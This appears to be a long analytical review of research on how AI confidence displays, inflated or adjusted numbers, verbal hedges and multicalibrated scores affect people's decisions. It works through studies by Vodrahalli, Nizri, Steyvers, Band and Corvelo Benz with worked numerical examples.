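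### When understatement is better

Vodrahalli and colleagues worked out a theoretical case in which a person is most accurate when the displayed confidence is lower than the model's own estimate. The person adopts the AI's answer whenever the AI seems more confident than they are. Their own confidence is miscalibrated, so that when they give one of the two options a probability of r, that option is correct with probability r².

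Someone who is 70% confident in option one is overconfident, because that option is correct only 49% of the time. If the AI recommends option two with a calibrated confidence of 60%, its advice is more likely to be correct, but the person ignores it because 60% is below 70%. To get the person to follow the advice, the designer should display a little over 70%.

A person choosing between two options is underconfident if they feel 70% sure of option two but are right 91% of the time. If the AI recommends option one with a calibrated confidence of 80%, the person switches to a worse answer. The designer should display a little under 70%, so that the person keeps option two.

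A display should therefore overstate the AI's confidence to people who are too sure of their own answers and understate it to people who are not sure enough. If people's confidence is accurate but they demand the 10-point margin described earlier, overstatement is the only useful adjustment. The best display then leaves the confidence unchanged for advice between 45% and 55%, because a boost big enough to make people follow that advice would do more harm than good. The curve in the trials instead boosted such advice the most. One reason is that the theoretical display sets a separate number for each combination of first answer and advice, while the trial curve did not depend on the person's answer.

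Both cases assume that the AI's confidence is already calibrated. If it isn't, the designer has to recalibrate it before adjusting the confidence shown to users, because otherwise nobody knows how good the advice is.

The trials in the 2022 study inflated the AI's confidence or held it constant. No group saw deliberately understated confidence, so the study's case for understatement is purely theoretical. Later summaries have blurred this difference. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026), for example, describes the study as finding that people did better with confidence skewed towards underconfidence or overconfidence.

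### Surer people are not always better off

Vodrahalli and colleagues measured success by final accuracy and by confidence in the right answer, and their strongest statistical result by far is for confidence. That measure is easy to raise without improving any decision. Suppose a person gets 80% of questions right and always claims to be 70% sure, which is 0.4 on the scale from −1 to +1. Their average confidence in the right answer is 0.8 × 0.4 − 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.24. If an inflated display leads them to claim 90% every time, the average doubles to 0.48, even though their answers haven't changed and they have gone from underconfident to overconfident.

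The payment scheme also makes the measure harder to interpret. The bonus rose in proportion to people's confidence in right answers and fell with their confidence in wrong ones. Someone who thinks they have a 60% chance of being right does best under this rule by claiming certainty, so people may not have reported their real confidence. According to the formula in the appendix, the bonus depended only on first answers, so participants had no financial reason to use the advice well.

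More confidence can help in some cases, such as when a doctor who has the right diagnosis but doubts it may order needless tests. People's confidence tends to drift towards the AI's, and *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) found that this can improve or damage their calibration depending on where they start. The drift can help underconfident people who are less sure than the AI, and overconfident people who are surer than it. An inflated display pulls more people's confidence upward. In the same study, when the AI acted as a peer, people whose own confidence was worse calibrated also had lower final accuracy in joint decisions (r = −0.43), though this correlation doesn't show that bad calibration caused the errors.

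The novices in the blood-cell experiment in *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* also drifted towards the AI. Those who saw its overcautious numbers picked up its general level of certainty but did not learn which cells they should be more certain about. Accuracy rose by about three or four points in all three groups, with no sign that the display made a difference. A display that gets people to take advice could therefore be bad for teaching them judgment.

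### People who know as much as the AI

The advice that Vodrahalli and colleagues tested was always better than the people receiving it, so they say it is important to find out whether some settings call for calibrated advice. They also write that the method is not yet suitable for practical use. In the preprint's abstract they "demonstrate" that inflated confidence can help. In the abstract published at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, they call the work "an initial exploration" that "suggests" it, a milder wording that fits the evidence better.

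In *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2025), medical doctors recruited online diagnosed patients from written symptoms, choosing among four conditions. The doctors were right 74% of the time on their own, and the simulated AI, whose confidence was calibrated, was right 71% of the time. If their errors are independent, only the AI is right in about 18 of every 100 cases and only the doctor in about 21, so pushing all the doctors towards the AI would slightly lower their accuracy on average.

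The doctors did leave a lot of good advice unused, however. They rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10 after every case. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low, against 40% at other times, and accepted 26% of its misdiagnoses when their trust was high, against 8% when it was lower. Showing a higher confidence might help a distrustful doctor and mislead a trusting one, and the same doctor can be both over 30 cases. A single curve for all users, like the 2022 one, would raise the confidence for both. Srinivasan and Thomason did not inflate the confidence for the doctors, so the possible effects of doing so are inferred from how the doctors responded to uninflated confidence.

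An inflated number may also have little effect on the people who most need correcting, those who are confident in a wrong answer. In *The Impact and Feasibility of Self-Confidence Shaping for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2025), participants were randomly told that the AI was either 80% or 51% accurate. Those who felt confident in their own answers accepted its recommendations significantly more often at 80%, but still only 16% of the time. Those who lacked confidence accepted them 39.8% of the time even at 51%, which is little better than a coin flip. The figure described the AI's overall accuracy, and people may respond differently to a confidence attached to each answer. Still, people's confidence in their own answers seems to matter at least as much as the number shown for the AI.

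### Feedback and later experiments

The inflated display in the 2022 study probably worked better because participants got no feedback, so they couldn't find out that advice marked 90% was less reliable than it looked. The coloured-dots experiment by Li and Steyvers included an overconfident AI and did give feedback, and it is closer to how a doctor or a trader uses a tool over months. A few dozen questions without feedback can show how people first react to an inflated number, but not whether they keep believing it.

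No direct replication of the 2022 trials seems to have appeared by late 2026, and the nearest experiments have mixed results. *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (2024) gave members of the public AI advice on cancer screening and found no significant difference in how they relied on it between calibrated confidence and the model's own uncalibrated confidence. That counts against the idea that calibration by itself improves decisions, but it is only weak support for inflation, because the lack of a significant difference doesn't show that the uncalibrated numbers were better. In *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024), an overconfident AI improved people's accuracy by 7.2 points, compared with 11.9 for a well-calibrated one.

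## Can the display be corrected for the way people misread probabilities?

The 2022 trials inflated the AI's confidence so that people would take its advice more often. A designer can also change the number for a narrower purpose, which is to get people to understand it. If a curve w describes how people turn the displayed number into a perceived one, the designer looks for the display that satisfies

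w(displayed confidence) = calibrated estimate

The correction can only be as accurate as the curve it uses to describe how people misread probabilities. Nizri and colleagues took their curve from prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's theory of how people choose under risk, and tested the correction on people making decisions about rain and loans.

### The weighting function and its inverse

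Prospect theory includes a weighting function, which gives the weight that a stated probability p carries in people's choices:

w(p) = p^γ ÷ (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

The parameter γ (gamma) sets the strength of the distortion. When γ is 1, the weight equals p and there is no distortion. Nizri and colleagues used 0.71, the value an international survey had estimated for Americans.

For a stated 80%, 0.8^0.71 is 0.853 and 0.2^0.71 is 0.319. They add up to 1.172, which becomes 1.251 when raised to the power 1/0.71, and 0.853 ÷ 1.251 is 0.682. People therefore weight 80% as if it were about 68%. The same sum for other probabilities gives:

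| Stated probability | Weight in choices |
|---|---|
| 10% | 17% |
| 30% | 33% |
| 50% | 46% |
| 70% | 60% |
| 80% | 68% |
| 90% | 79% |
| 95% | 86% |

The two columns are equal at about 39%. People underweight anything above that and overweight anything below it.

To give a true 80% a weight of 80%, the designer has to display 90.9%. No simple formula produces that number, though a computer can find it by trial and error. Nizri and colleagues used an approximation instead:

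w⁻¹(p) ≈ p^(1/γ) ÷ (p^(1/γ) + (1 − p)^(1/γ))^(1/γ)

For a true 80% this gives 94.3%, which people would weight like 85%. The approximation overshoots by five points at that value, and the error grows towards the top of the scale:

| True probability | Exact inverse | Approximation | Weight people give the approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 70% | 71% | 61% |
| 70% | 82% | 85% | 73% |
| 80% | 91% | 94% | 85% |
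| 90% | 97% | 99.8% | 99% |
| 95% | 99% | 101% | impossible |

Nizri and colleagues report that the formula's average error across the whole scale is less than one percentage point. It is nearly exact in the lower half, but more than three points off for displays of around 90%, which matter most for confident advice. Above a true probability of about 91%, it returns more than 100%, so a real display would need a cap. Their experiments therefore tested a stronger correction at the top of the scale than the theory calls for, and someone whose true chance of rain is 90% would see near certainty.

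### Rain forecasts and loans

In the first experiment, 150 American workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online labour market, imagined planning an outdoor activity. Each saw 20 rain forecasts and, with no other information, rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to cancel. They then learned whether it had rained, recalled the forecast and the outcome, and rated their trust in the system from 1 to 7.

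In the second, 175 people played loan officers. They read an applicant's details, rated how likely they were to approve the loan, then saw the system's probability of repayment and could change their rating. They earned a bonus for good decisions.

Each person used only one of five versions of the system, with 30 people per version for rain and 35 for loans:

| Version | What people saw |
|---|---|
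| Uncalibrated | the neural network's own probabilities |
| Calibrated | probabilities after isotonic regression |
| Calibrated and corrected | calibrated probabilities passed through the approximate inverse |
| Uncalibrated and corrected | the network's own probabilities passed through it |
| Random | numbers like the calibrated and corrected ones, with outcomes drawn at random |

The correlation between the system's predictions and each person's ratings, averaged across people, was highest for the calibrated and corrected version in both experiments. Its advantage over every other version was significant (p < 0.05), except that for loans its advantage over the uncalibrated and corrected version was not. Calibration alone raised the correlation marginally for rain and lowered it slightly for loans.

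Stated trust followed a different pattern. The random version got the lowest ratings, and the other four did not differ significantly. Trust also did not change significantly between the first scenario and the last. Nizri and colleagues suspect that people find it hard to rate their trust and that their actions reveal it better. They may be right, but people can also respond more strongly to a more extreme number without trusting its source any more.

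The finding is decent evidence that a corrected display makes people's actions track the system more closely, but the size of the effect is uncertain because each experiment had about 30 people per version and ten possible comparisons. *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* reports a cancer screening experiment that found no clear difference between calibrated and uncalibrated probabilities. It suggests that people may have responded to a raw 94% and a calibrated 85% in the same way. This is another reason for caution, because the correction that Nizri and colleagues applied moves numbers by about as much.

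### Why tracking the model is not deciding well

People's ratings can correlate highly with the system's numbers and still lead to the wrong decisions. Nizri and colleagues open with a couple planning an outdoor wedding, who would probably move it indoors at a 30% chance of rain. Suppose the forecasts are 10%, 40%, 60% and 90%, equally often. The couple should rate cancelling the outdoor plan at 1, 5, 5 and 5, which has a correlation of 0.79 with the forecasts. Another couple with the same priorities rates it at 1, 2, 4 and 5. Their correlation is higher, at 0.98, but they would wrongly keep the wedding outdoors at a 40% chance of rain.

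The correction can also raise the correlation just by spreading the numbers out. Suppose the true chance of rain is 20% on half the days and 80% on the rest, and a person's rating is 1 plus four times the displayed probability, plus random variation with a standard deviation of 1. The ratings have a correlation of 0.77 with the calibrated display. The approximate inverse changes the two forecasts to 13% and 94%. If the person responds to numbers as before, the correlation rises to 0.85 because the numbers are further apart and the random variation is the same, even though the person understands probabilities no better. The correction also raised the correlation for rain when Nizri and colleagues applied it to the uncalibrated network, which fits this explanation, although that combination made little difference for loans.

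The loan experiment measured decision quality through a bonus. A rating of 5 earned 10 cents if the borrower repaid and cost 10 cents if they defaulted, a rating of 1 did the reverse, and ratings of 4 and 2 did the same for 5 cents. The best response is therefore 5 whenever repayment is more likely than not and 1 otherwise. The model was right on about 81% of loans, so someone who always gave a 5 or a 1 based on its prediction would have earned about $1.20 on average over 20 loans. The average bonus was only 31 cents, partly because one version had random outcomes, but the gap still suggests that people had a lot to gain from using the model better. Nizri and colleagues report the bonus only for all 175 people combined, so we don't know whether the people who saw corrected numbers earned more.

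A person who followed the best rule would gain nothing from the correction, since they would treat 60% and 95% alike. They could even lose slightly, because the approximate inverse displays about 51% for a true 47%, which would lead them to approve a loan that will probably default.

### A decision weight is not a belief

The approach also assumes that the weighting function describes what people think a number means. Prospect theory derives the function from choices between gambles. Someone who would swap an 80% chance of $100 for a sure $68 acts as though the chance were 68%, assuming they value each extra dollar equally. But they may know that the chance is 80% and prefer to avoid the risk.

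The function can't describe beliefs literally. It gives a 50% chance a weight of 46%, but nobody who bets on a fair coin believes that heads and tails each have a 46% chance. In the loan example, the weights for an 80% chance of repayment and a 20% chance of default are 68% and 25%, which add up to only 93%. The corrected display therefore depends on which outcome the designer names. If the screen shows the chance of repayment, the exact inverse turns 80% into 91%. If it shows the chance of default, the inverse turns 20% into 13.5%, which implies an 86.5% chance of repayment.

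If the 68% reflects the officer's caution rather than a misreading, displaying 91% gives her a false belief that happens to offset that caution in her decisions. Those decisions may be closer to a risk-neutral person's, but she may have good reasons to be cautious with the bank's money, and she will also repeat the 91% to her manager.

Measurements of how people judge an AI's answers suggest the opposite correction. The linear log-odds curve from the coloured-dots experiment implied that a designer should display about 76% to convey a true 80%, while prospect theory implies 91%. Both curves come from people's choices, but in the experiment people judged whether an AI was right, whereas the prospect theory curve comes from how they valued gambles. The prospect theory figure also depends a good deal on γ, falling to 87% if γ is 0.8 instead of 0.71. Nizri and colleagues acknowledge that γ varies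 with the task, the person and the culture, and they would like to estimate it for each use. Until someone does, a designer who borrows a curve from another task can't be sure that the correction goes in the right direction.

### What people take from a chatbot's wording

Chatbots mostly convey confidence in words, which have no exact values. "Probably" means whatever readers take it to mean, so choosing a phrase by how readers understand it seems much less odd than displaying 91% when the model's estimate is 80%. Whether either practice counts as translation or deception is a separate question.

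In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues measured how closely people's confidence in a language model's answers matches the model's own confidence. They used GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 on multiple-choice exam questions and a version of GPT-4o on trivia. For the exam questions, they measured the model's confidence as the probability it gave to its chosen answer relative to the other options. For trivia, they asked the model whether its own answer was true and used the probability it gave to "true". In the first experiment, 122 people read each question with the model's ordinary explanation, without seeing the model's confidence, and estimated the chance that the answer was right.

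The models could tell their right answers from their wrong ones fairly well, with AUCs between 0.75 and 0.78. People reading the explanations scored between 0.59 and 0.60, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. On the exam questions, people also greatly overestimated how often the models were right. Steyvers and colleagues had picked questions from across the range of model confidence, so the models got only about half of the exam questions right. The overestimate may be smaller on everyday questions.

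In a second experiment, with 179 people, the models opened their explanations with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". People's estimates rose with each step. People also trusted long explanations more than short ones, and short ones more than a bare statement such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]". The longer explanations didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones (the AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for bare statements). A model could therefore choose its hedge well and still make readers too confident by writing a longer explanation.

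Steyvers and colleagues then estimated what would happen if the wording matched the model's confidence. Different people had seen the same question with different wordings, so the researchers kept only the ratings where a low-confidence answer came with "I am not sure", a high-confidence one with "I am sure", and so on. In this subset, people's estimates were closer to the models' real accuracy and better separated right answers from wrong ones. But nobody in the study used a system that consistently matched its wording to its confidence. Users of such a system might learn to rely on the wording more, which would probably strengthen the effect.

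Better estimates did not lead to better answers. People who answered the exam questions themselves after reading the model's explanation agreed with it 82% of the time. When they disagreed, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. Matched wording didn't raise their accuracy, because someone who correctly suspects that an answer is wrong still needs to know a better one. An honest "I am not sure" could help more when readers can look the answer up or ask someone else, which the study did not allow.

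Matching words to the model's confidence also requires that confidence to be accurate. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Moore, 2026) found that current models are still overconfident on average, most of all on hard tasks, and underconfident on the easiest ones. A designer would have to correct this before addressing how readers interpret the phrasing.

### Scoring the reader's forecast

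*Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) defines calibration in terms of the reader. A model writes a paragraph, and a reader uses it to answer a related question by giving each possible answer a probability. The model is "linguistically calibrated" for that reader if those probabilities are calibrated, whether or not the paragraph's sentences are calibrated when taken literally.

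This definition makes long texts easier to deal with because a reader's forecast about one question has a single confidence to check. A paragraph about a racing-car designer may contain ten claims and several kinds of hedge, with no one confidence level for the whole paragraph.

Band and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B, a small open model, in two stages. First, the model wrote eight paragraphs on each topic, and a larger model merged them into one summary whose wording expressed more confidence in claims that appeared in more of the paragraphs. They then trained the small model to write such summaries directly. In the second stage, which used reinforcement learning, the model wrote paragraphs and received a reward equal to the logarithm of the probability that a simulated reader then gave to the right answer.

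This is the log loss from the 2022 study with its sign reversed. It penalises false certainty, and the average score is highest when readers' confidence matches how often the answer is right. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model's preferred one is right 60% of the time. A paragraph that leaves readers 60% sure of that answer scores 0.6 × ln 0.6 + 0.4 × ln 0.4 = −0.67 on average, while one that leaves them 90% sure scores 0.6 × ln 0.9 + 0.4 × ln 0.1 = −0.98.

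Band and colleagues tested the result with human readers on 1,008 trivia questions. The comparison was a version of the same model that they had trained only to get its facts right:

| Model | Accuracy of readers' top answer | Readers' calibration error (ECE) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained for factual accuracy | 59.6% | 0.404 |
| After the first stage | 57.4% | 0.163 |
| After both stages | 60.1% | 0.116 |

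The improvement is large, but most of it comes from the first stage, which doesn't involve a reader. The comparison model never expressed doubt, so readers treated everything it wrote as certain, and their calibration error equaled its error rate. Any model that hedged sensibly would have beaten it. The second stage, which rewards the reader's forecast, reduced calibration error from 0.163 to 0.116, with slightly overlapping 95% confidence intervals. With simulated readers, the second stage also helped on topics outside the training data, but the error there remained high, falling from 0.389 to 0.342 on biomedical questions.

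### Judging the text or judging the reader

In most other work on training language models to state their confidence, the reward depends on the statement itself. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) adds a Brier score to the usual reward for a right answer. This score penalises the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) uses a similar rule. A model that states a probability p receives 2p − p² if its answer is right and −p² if it is wrong. If the answer is right with probability q, the average reward is 2pq − p². This is highest when p equals q, so the model does best by stating the true probability, whoever is reading.

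A reader-based reward can favour a different number. Suppose the answer is right 80% of the time and that readers really do believe what the weighting function implies, so that they take 80% to mean 68% and 91% to mean 80%. The same scoring rule then ranks the two displays in opposite orders, depending on whether it scores the display or the belief:

| Display | Readers' belief | Score of the display | Score of the belief |
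|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 68% | 0.640 | 0.626 |
| 91% | 80% | 0.628 | 0.640 |

The prospect-theory correction and Band and colleagues' definition share the idea of choosing whatever message leaves the reader with the right probability. If readers take every number at face value, the two standards agree.

Scoring the reader's forecasts accounts for anything that changes their belief, including the length effect that Steyvers and colleagues found, while scoring the stated number ignores those influences. But anyone with a log of a model's answers can check whether its stated probabilities match its record, whereas checking readers' forecasts requires asking readers. The results can also vary by audience, since the same paragraph can be calibrated for engineers and miscalibrated for their customers. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) lists calibration to the outcomes of a listener's response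 as a direction for future work, and asks whether verbal hedges need exact calibration at all.

### Who stands in for the reader

Training requires far more forecasts than people can supply, so developers simulate the reader, and the quality of the correction depends on how accurate the simulation is. Band and colleagues trained two small networks to imitate the forecasts of Claude 2, a larger language model. They also penalised the model they were training for drifting far from its first-stage behaviour, so that it could not earn rewards by exploiting quirks of the simulated reader.

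Band and colleagues did not design their human test to find out whether ordinary people misread the paragraphs. They asked readers to interpret the text literally and ignore what they already knew. Of 117 candidates, 32 passed a first test and the best 15 went on to the main task, but the researchers then dropped five whose answers no longer agreed well with Claude's. Even among the remaining ten, the correlation between human and Claude readings of the final model's confidence was only 0.63. The results show that readers who interpret the text literally end up fairly well calibrated, but not that the method corrects for misreading. Band and colleagues suggest tailoring confidence statements to particular groups of users as future work.

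*LACIE* (2024) reports a similar approach with another language model as the listener. Models trained for the listener's calibration separated right answers from wrong ones better than models trained for truthfulness alone, by an average of 13.3 points of AUC on a 100-point scale. The training also made the models decline to answer more often. Because the listener was a model, the result mainly shows that one model can learn to convey its uncertainty to another.

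Language models are imperfect substitutes for people in testing how readers interpret a display. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) describes earlier research in which models translated phrases such as "very likely" into numbers much as people do, but gave different numbers depending on whether they already believed the statement. A simulated reader might therefore take "probably" to mean a higher probability when the claim is familiar from its training data.

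Another option is to look up how people read each phrase instead of simulating it. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) takes its hedges from a meta-analysis of how people interpret 35 expressions, from "impossible" to "definite". *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) builds a larger dictionary by having three language models rate each phrase from 0 to 100, with human ratings as examples. It stores a spread of values for each phrase, which is more realistic than a single value because people disagree about what "likely" means. A dictionary still can't capture the rest of the message, and *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) cites evidence that people's reactions depend heavily on exactly how a model phrases its doubt.

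*Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) comes closest so far to simulating a reader from real behaviour. Its simulator learned from decisions that people had made after reading a text and an explanation of it, so it doesn't rely on a language model's guess about human readers. On new texts, it predicted people's decisions with 71% accuracy and a calibration error of 0.04. Its predictions then serve as the reward for training the model that writes the explanations. But people's decisions reflect how much risk they will accept as well as what they believe, so a model trained this way could learn to offset its readers' caution, much as the 91% display does.

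## Why can a calibrated confidence mislead someone who has information of their own?

Even someone who reads the AI's confidence correctly can make avoidable mistakes if she knows things the AI doesn't. A calibrated 70% is accurate on average across all the cases that get a 70%, and what she knows may put a particular case well above or below that average. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez proved in 2023 that in some situations, no natural way of using a calibrated confidence gives the best decisions. They propose computing the displayed number from both the person's own confidence and the AI's.

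In this section, confidence means the chance of one fixed outcome, because the theory requires it. Until now, it has mostly meant the chance that the AI's recommended answer is right, which is never below 50% when there are two possible answers. For the loan officer, the fixed outcome is repayment, so if her AI displays 30%, it predicts default. Her own confidence is also the chance she gives to repayment.

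### Monotone policies

A decision policy is a rule that gives a decision for every pair of confidences, the person's (h) and the AI's (b). It is monotone if raising either confidence never turns a yes into a no:

if h ≤ h′ and b ≤ b′, then π(h, b) ≤ π(h′, b′)

Here π is 1 for lending and 0 for refusing. If the officer lends to people she has doubts about when the AI displays 70%, then under a monotone policy she also lends to people she feels good about at 70% and to people she has doubts about at 80%. Always following the AI is monotone, and so is lending whenever the average of her own confidence and the displayed confidence is above 50%.

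Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez assume that a rational person would use a monotone policy, because both confidences are supposed to rise with the chance of repayment. To use any other policy, the officer would have to know that some combination of high confidences goes with a lower chance of repayment. She could learn that only from many outcomes, sorted by combination.

### An example in which every monotone policy falls short

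Here is an invented case. The AI reads applicants' financial records. The officer interviews them, and she warms to ambitious people. Among applicants with weak finances, ambition gets debts paid. Among those with strong finances, it tends to mean that they are about to borrow too much. The AI displays either 70% or 30%, the officer's confidence is either low or high, and each of the four combinations has 100 applicants:

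| AI displays | Officer's confidence | Applicants who repay | Best decision | Best monotone decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | low | 95 | lend | lend |
| 70% | high | 45 | refuse | lend |
| 30% | low | 0 | refuse | refuse |
| 30% | high | 60 | lend | lend |

The AI is perfectly calibrated. Of the 200 applicants it gives a 70% chance of repaying, 140 repay, and of the 200 it gives a 30% chance, 60 repay. The officer's confidence is also slightly informative on average, since 52.5% of the people she feels good about repay, compared with 47.5% of those she doubts.

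The best policy chooses the more likely outcome in every row, and is right about 95 + 55 + 100 + 60 = 310 of the 400 applicants, or 77.5%. But it refuses applicants when both confidences are at their highest and lends to others when one of them is lower, which a monotone policy can't do. If a monotone policy refuses the group with the highest confidences, it has to refuse everyone, and is right half the time. To do better, it has to lend to that group and accept 55 defaults. With the best choice in the other three rows, it is then right about 95 + 45 + 100 + 60 = 300 applicants, or 75%. Lending to a random share of the top group doesn't help, because a monotone policy can't lend to any other group at a higher rate.

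Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez show more generally that even when an AI's confidence is perfectly calibrated, every monotone policy can do worse than the best policy. The loss in the loan example is only 2.5 points, but it can be much larger. Suppose the AI displays either 49% or 50%. At 49%, the repayment rate is 98% among applicants the officer doubts and 0% among those she likes. At 50%, it is 0% among those she doubts and 100% among those she likes. The AI is again calibrated. The best policy is right 99.5% of the time, and the best monotone policy is right 75.5% of the time.

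That second case is contrived, since each confidence is nearly useless alone but the two together reveal almost everything. An existence proof doesn't establish how common the problem is. In the loan example from the first section, the AI gave every applicant 80%, and 90% of the applicants the officer liked repaid, compared with 70% of the rest. Because the applicants she liked were more likely to repay, a monotone policy would have lost nothing.

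### Human-aligned confidence

What goes wrong in the table is that the chance of repayment drops from 95% to 45% when the officer's confidence rises and the AI's stays at 70%. Human-aligned confidence excludes drops like this. An AI's confidence is α-aligned with a person's if

P(repays | h, b) − P(repays | h′, b′) ≤ α whenever h ≤ h′ and b ≤ b′

In words, when neither confidence falls, the true chance may fall by at most α. (The full definition also lets a small share of the cases at each level of the person's confidence be exceptions.) With α = 0 the alignment is perfect, and there is always a monotone policy that is as good as any policy. For larger values, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez prove that some monotone policy comes within a fixed distance of the best one:

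average loss ≤ α × (cost of refusing a repayer + 1.5 × cost of lending to a defaulter)

If only accuracy matters, both costs are 1 and the loss is at most 2.5α, so a tolerance of 2 points limits the loss to 5 points. For the doctor in the first section, who considers a missed disease four times as bad as a needless treatment, the same tolerance allows a loss of up to 5.5 × 0.02 = 0.11 per patient, equivalent to 11 needless treatments per 100 patients. The bound is loose, and it is informative only when the alignment is already good. In the loan example, α is 0.5 if no cases count as exceptions, so the bound is 125 points, while the true loss is 2.5.

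Alignment depends only on the order of the AI's numbers. An inflated display like the 2022 curve changes every number by a fixed rule that keeps them in order, so it can't create or destroy alignment. The officer will see the same new number in place of 70% for the applicants who repay 95% of the time and for those who repay 45% of the time.

An ordinary calibrated display can already be aligned, meaning that the true chance of repayment never falls as the AI's or the loan officer's confidence rises. This is the case if 25% of the applicants she doubts and 35% of those she likes repay when the AI displays 30%, and 65% and 75% repay when it displays 70%. If she wants to lend only when repayment is more than 70% likely, she should lend at a displayed 70% to applicants she likes but not to those she doubts. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (2026) proves that under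 perfect alignment the best policy is a cut-off on the AI's confidence, with a separate cut-off for each level of the person's confidence.

The same paper gives an algorithm that learns the cut-offs from experience. For each new case, it uses earlier outcomes to estimate how well every possible cut-off would have worked at the person's current level of confidence, then applies the best one. The guaranteed limit on its total losses from learning does not grow with the number of different confidences the AI can display. But the algorithm needs to see the outcome after every decision, and a bank never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid. The algorithm also depends on alignment. With the four groups in the table, an officer who feels good about an applicant should lend at 30% and refuse at 70%, and no cut-off can produce those decisions.

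### Recomputing the confidence at each level of the person's own

Multicalibration, which here means calibration within each level of the person's confidence, is one way to get alignment. Suppose the AI's confidence is off by at most α/2 within each level. Then the true chance for a pair (h, b) is at most b + α/2, and the true chance for a pair (h′, b′) is at least b′ − α/2. If b is no larger than b′, the first chance can exceed the second by at most α, as α-alignment requires. The AI's confidence is also calibrated, so people can take it at face value, which alignment alone doesn't guarantee.

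Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez describe two algorithms for this, the simpler of which is uniform-mass binning. The designer collects past cases that record the person's confidence before seeing any advice, the AI's confidence, and the outcome. She groups the cases by the person's confidence level, sorts each group by the AI's confidence, and divides it into bins of equal size. She then calculates the share of cases in each bin that turned out positive. For a new case, the software finds the bin that matches the person's confidence level and the AI's confidence, and displays that bin's share.

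Suppose the 400 applicants are the past cases, with two bins per level. Among people the officer doubts, none of the hundred applicants in the lower bin (at 30%) repaid, while 95 of the hundred in the upper bin (at 70%) did. Among people she likes, 60% in the lower bin and 45% in the upper bin repaid. So the software now displays 0% or 95% when she has doubts, and 60% or 45% when she doesn't. If she lends whenever the display is above 50%, she makes the best decision in all four groups and is right 77.5% of the time. Her new policy is monotone because it depends only on the displayed number.

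The other algorithm comes from research on fairness in machine learning. It cuts the AI's confidence into bins of fixed width, checks every combination of bin and level, corrects the confidence wherever it is too far from the truth, and repeats until no combination is off by more than a set tolerance, α. According to the guarantees in the 2023 paper, halving α multiplies the number of past cases needed by about 45 for this algorithm, compared with four for uniform-mass binning with a fixed number of bins.

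Even the algorithm that needs less data needs 2,400 cases if there are three levels of confidence, eight bins in each and 100 cases per bin. A share near 50% in one of those bins would still have a standard error of 5 points, and cutting that to 2.5 points takes 9,600 cases. Few officers have made that many decisions with a recorded first opinion, so in practice the designer would pool many people's records. But one person's "fairly confident" may be more reliable than another's, in which case the pooled numbers are calibrated for the group and not for any one officer.

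The officer also has to stop adding her own opinion to the AI's confidence. Suppose she likes an applicant, sees 45% and reasons that the AI is only slightly against him, so her good impression should settle it. The 45% already includes her good impression, so she has counted it twice. People who give advice too little weight, as most do in the coin-guessing studies, are especially likely to do this. Under multicalibration, the best response is simply to act on the number as it stands, but people won't necessarily do that.

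### An adjusted number that is still true

The recomputed confidence differs from what the AI would have shown on its own, sometimes by a lot. Suppose the AI would give an applicant a 30% chance of repaying based on his records. A loan officer who likes him sees 60% instead. The 60% is still correct in the ordinary sense, because 60 of every 100 such applicants repay.

Nalisnick and colleagues define calibration relative to a grouping of cases. A predictor is calibrated for a grouping if the number it gives each case equals the average rate in that case's group. If all cases are in one group, the calibrated number is the overall base rate, and if every case is its own group, it is the exact chance for that case. The AI's 30% is calibrated for groups formed from financial records, and the 60% is calibrated for groups that also use the officer's opinion. Both numbers are therefore calibrated,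 but the 60% uses more information.

Showing 91% to offset people's misreading of a calibrated 80% is different from recomputing the confidence when the evidence changes. The designer has no group of cases in mind in which the AI is right 91% of the time, and is giving up accuracy to influence the reader.

If two officers interview the same applicant and only one likes him, the software shows them different numbers, and neither is an error. An officer who repeats her number to a manager has to say that it includes her own view, or the manager may take it for an independent second opinion.

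### What four real tasks show

To see whether this matters with real people, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez reanalysed public data on the same four tasks that Vodrahalli and colleagues used in their trials of inflated confidence. They kept only the American participants who had been told that the advice was 80% accurate, which left 15,063 predictions by 471 people. They sorted the AI's confidence into eight bins and the person's initial confidence into three, then looked for pairs of cells where neither confidence fell from one to the other but the true rate did. They ignored cells with fewer than 30 predictions.

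The table gives the ECE and the largest such drop for each task. The last three columns give the AUC, which here is the chance that a random case with a positive outcome gets a higher confidence than a random one with a negative outcome.

| Task | Largest drop | ECE | AI alone | People before advice | People after advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 1.3 points | 0.066 | 84.4% | 79.0% | 84.7% |
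| Art | 5.8 points | 0.084 | 86.7% | 72.7% | 82.0% |
| Sarcasm | 22.4 points | 0.085 | 89.9% | 82.5% | 86.5% |
| Census | 29.8 points | 0.109 | 80.0% | 77.3% | 79.9% |

People with advice did better than people without it on every task, but they beat the AI only on the cities task, where alignment was almost perfect. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez present this as support for the theory. They also found that the higher the AI's confidence was, the more people raised their own, regardless of their initial view. This is the monotone response the theory assumes. But participants got no feedback on individual questions, so they could not discover combinations of their own confidence and the AI's in which higher AI confidence meant the answer was less likely to be right. The finding describes how people respond at first, and perhaps not how they would respond after a year with the same tool.

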